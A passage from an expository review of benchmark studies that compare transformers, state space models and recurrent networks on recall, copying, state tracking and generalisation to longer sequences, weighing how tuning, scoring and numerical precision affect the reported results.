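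The size of the effect depends on tuning. At its best learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, which cuts the gain from 0.47 to 0.13. Mamba-2 without the convolution never got above 0.172. This conflicts with the earlier study, where removing Mamba's convolution lowered its score by only one percentage point. Boesch and Wee tried just three learning rates for the networks without convolutions, so they may themselves have missed a narrow range that works. Their implementation may also be partly responsible, because the official Mamba-2 software scored 0.867 at the same state size, against 0.592 for theirs. That gap is larger than many that researchers report between architectures.

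They also checked whether the networks were just favouring certain values instead of using the key-value pairs. After training, they reassigned the values to different keys in the test sequences and counted how often the networks still gave the original answer. This happened at close to the rate expected from guessing, so the networks had learned to use the pairs.

A harder version put only four pairs at the start, followed by irrelevant symbols and then the question. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and a third recurrent design all scored at chance, even on sequences of 64 symbols, while a transformer scored 1.000. Recurrent networks can solve this task, however, if the training data suits them. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, an unchanged recurrent network went from 0.021 to 1.000. Seven of ten runs succeeded with varied distances, compared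 with one in ten with a fixed distance, even when the fixed-distance runs had extra questions to learn from.

At 512 symbols, all six runs failed when the distance grew on a fixed schedule, and all six succeeded when it grew only while accuracy held up. The training schedule therefore caused the chance-level accuracy, and a single run under either schedule would have been poor evidence about the architecture.

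### Longer sequences than in training

Testing on longer sequences can show that a network has learned a rule that works only at the training lengths. Hartl and colleagues trained five networks on sequences of up to 128 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 2,048. In the AⁿBⁿ task, a correct string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs, and AⁿBⁿCⁿ adds the same number of Cs. xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, can combine layers that add information to a matrix with layers whose updates depend nonlinearly on the previous state. xLSTM[1:0] has only the first kind, while xLSTM[1:1] has both.

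| Network | AⁿBⁿ at 128 | AⁿBⁿ at 2,048 | AⁿBⁿCⁿ at 2,048 | Parity at 128 | Parity at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM[1:0] | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| xLSTM[1:1] | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.443 | 0.352 | 0.012 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.322 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Gated DeltaNet[−1,1] | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.233 | 1.000 | 0.472 |

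All five networks tie on AⁿBⁿ at the training length but differ by up to 74 points at length 2,048. The near-zero parity scores are surprising, since guessing odd or even would be right half the time. They would make sense if a sequence counted as correct only when every running answer was right, but the researchers describe the score as accuracy at the final position.

Hartl and colleagues attribute the counting results to how each network writes to its memory. Mamba-2 links how much it writes to how much it forgets, and Gated DeltaNet overwrites old values, which should make counting difficult. The table supports this only in part, because Gated DeltaNet[−1,1] also overwrites old values but has the best score on AⁿBⁿ at 2,048 and the worst on AⁿBⁿCⁿ. The figures are the best of five runs, with no spread reported, and the comparison comes from the group that developed xLSTM. The perfect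 parity scores of xLSTM[1:1] at 16 times the training length are much stronger evidence than the smaller differences in counting.

### Why a network fails at greater length

One possible cause is a shortcut. If every training string had 128 symbols, a network could recognise AⁿBⁿ by checking that the Bs begin at position 65, without comparing the two counts. This check resembles the rule of copying the symbol halfway along a sequence, and would fail on strings of any other length.

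A network may also have learned the right rule but lack the precision to apply it to long sequences. Hartl and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. A string of 2,048 symbols can have 1,024 As, so a plain count stored in this format would become inaccurate. Gradual information loss can have a similar effect. If a memory keeps 99% of its content at each step, 28% is left after 128 steps and about a billionth after 2,048. Gated DeltaNet[−1,1] scored 1.000 on parity at 512 symbols and 0.472 at 2,048. Gradual loss would fit these scores better than a rule tied to length 128, which should already have failed at 512.

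Transformers may fail on longer strings because of the way they encode position. Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained networks to find a pair of symbols in a string and return the three that follow it. The training strings had up to 100 symbols and the test strings up to 1,000. A transformer with rotary positions did poorly on the longer strings, while one without any position encoding held up about as well as Mamba-2. The two transformers differed only in their encoding, so the poor result is not evidence against attention itself. However, the transformer without position encoding needed more training data, as much as the state space models. Networks that combined attention with Mamba layers did best, and got noticeably worse only at about ten times the training length.

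The networks that Hartl and colleagues tested had no position encoding, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. The researchers did not test the other two explanations. Rerunning the trained networks with higher-precision numbers would be a good way to start, since it would take little compute.

### How much data state tracking takes

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how few training examples a network needs to learn a state-tracking task, testing only at sequence lengths used in training. At each dataset size they tried three learning rates with five random seeds each, and counted the task as learned if any of the 15 runs succeeded. They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and a dense state space model, in which each input can change the whole state rather than just rescale its parts.

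The table covers sequences of 2 to 20 symbols. In the modulo 5 addition task, the network adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 5.

| Task | Feedback in training | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Addition modulo 5 | running totals written after the input | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |
| Addition modulo 5 | running total beside each input | 2,000,000 | 80 | 10 |

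The ranking of transformers and recurrent networks reverses when the form of feedback changes. When the network writes the totals after the input, a transformer can look back at its own earlier totals, while a recurrent network has to recall the whole input from its state. When each total appears beside its input symbol, the recurrent network only has to update its state once per symbol. A paper that used only one format could correctly report a huge advantage for either architecture, depending on the format.

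Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether networks learn one rule for all lengths. They added up the examples needed to train a separate network for each length, then divided the total by the number needed to train one network on all lengths. A ratio well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. In addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks had high ratios in the formats that suited them. The transformer's ratio was about 1 or lower. It fell to 0.28 when the transformer wrote out the totals, which means that one network for all lengths needed over three times as many examples as the separate networks combined. Networks with high ratios also tended to succeed on sequences longer than any in training. The transformer's low ratio suggests that it had learned a separate solution for each length, a problem the ratio can detect without a test on longer sequences.

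### Sixteen tasks, twenty-four architectures

The Tasklets suite of Zuhri and colleagues tests recall, copying and state tracking, along with memorisation, counting, stacks and formal languages. Transformers and other networks with full attention did best on recall, closely followed by some relatives of DeltaNet. Most state space models and other networks that only rescale their state did worse on recall and copying. The LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative, did poorly on both but much better than the rest on state tracking, where attention and the newer recurrent designs scored near zero. Counting was hard for almost every network.

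Some of these gaps may be artefacts of the set-up. Zuhri and colleagues tried three learning rates, each ten times the last, with one random seed. A search this coarse can miss the narrow range of learning rates that works for Mamba, so its low recall scores are weak evidence of a limit in the architecture. They also tested every network only at the sequence length used in training.

The state-tracking scores are near zero partly because the scoring is strict. A sequence of 128 symbols counts as correct only if every running answer is right, so a model with 99% accuracy at each step would get about 28% of sequences right. Errors compound in the same way in the restaurant bots' per-dialogue scores. On memorisation, stacks and one of the formal languages, the researchers averaged accuracy over individual answers, so scores on different tasks are not directly comparable. They also ran Gated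 DeltaProduct, an extension of Gated DeltaNet meant for state tracking, without the option to reverse signs, which Gated DeltaNet had needed to solve parity.

The transformer may also have had too little data. Tasklets provides 100,000 training sequences for addition modulo 10, with a running total at each of 128 steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a larger transformer needed 131,400 examples for the same kind of task with only 30 steps.

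Despite these problems, the studies agree that transformers learn recall and copying easily under many settings, and that networks with nonlinear updates learn state tracking easily when given suitable feedback. The studies disagree about how poor state space models are at recall, and results vary with the learning rate, width, convolution and training schedule. A detailed ranking of the newer designs on recall is therefore unreliable, but the difference between a transformer and an LSTM across the two kinds of task is probably reliable.

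### What follows from a fixed-size state

Some limits need no benchmark. Suppose a network has to copy any string of *n* symbols from a vocabulary of *W*. There are *W*ⁿ such strings, and a state of *b* bits can take only 2ᵇ values. If two strings leave the network in the same state, it will continue in the same way after both and copy at least one of them wrongly. Perfect copying therefore requires

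*b* ≥ *n* log₂ *W*

Nishikawa and Suzuki cite a 2024 result by Samy Jelassi and colleagues that a network's memory must grow in proportion to the length of the strings it copies, even if it is allowed to fail on half of them. However well researchers train a network with a fixed-size state, it therefore cannot reliably copy strings beyond some length. A transformer can in principle copy them because its memory grows with the input.

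This bound rarely explains the scores above, though. Copying 128 symbols from the Tasklets vocabulary of 292 requires storing about 1,050 bits. The LSTM in that study has 256 numbers in its hidden state, or 4,096 bits at 16 bits each. At the same precision, the 1,024 numbers that Boesch and Wee allowed can hold over 16,000 bits, while 32 pairs need a few hundred. A network may not be able to use all those bits, but the bound does not rule out success at these sizes.

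Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that a two-layer state space model, with ordinary network layers in between, can copy long strings with very few parameters. Their theorem does not show that a small fixed state is enough, because they count parameters rather than memory, and their model applies a filter as long as the input, which gives it access to the whole string.

In theory, too, each family has an advantage on some tasks. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies networks that predict numbers from noisy examples. When the network has to find an earlier item by its content, they prove that the state space models they consider need exponentially more width than attention to achieve the same rate of error. When it has to combine items at known positions, state space models need less memory than attention. Unlike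 the counting argument, their bound on width does not depend on how precisely the state stores numbers.

For state tracking, Hartl and colleagues cite theorems implying that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, transformers and Mamba-style models of fixed depth cannot track permutations of five items in sequences of every length. The theorems don't rule out success at 128 symbols, and they don't cover transformers that write out intermediate steps. They also don't cover parity or permutations of three items, so a transformer's failure on those tasks needs another explanation.
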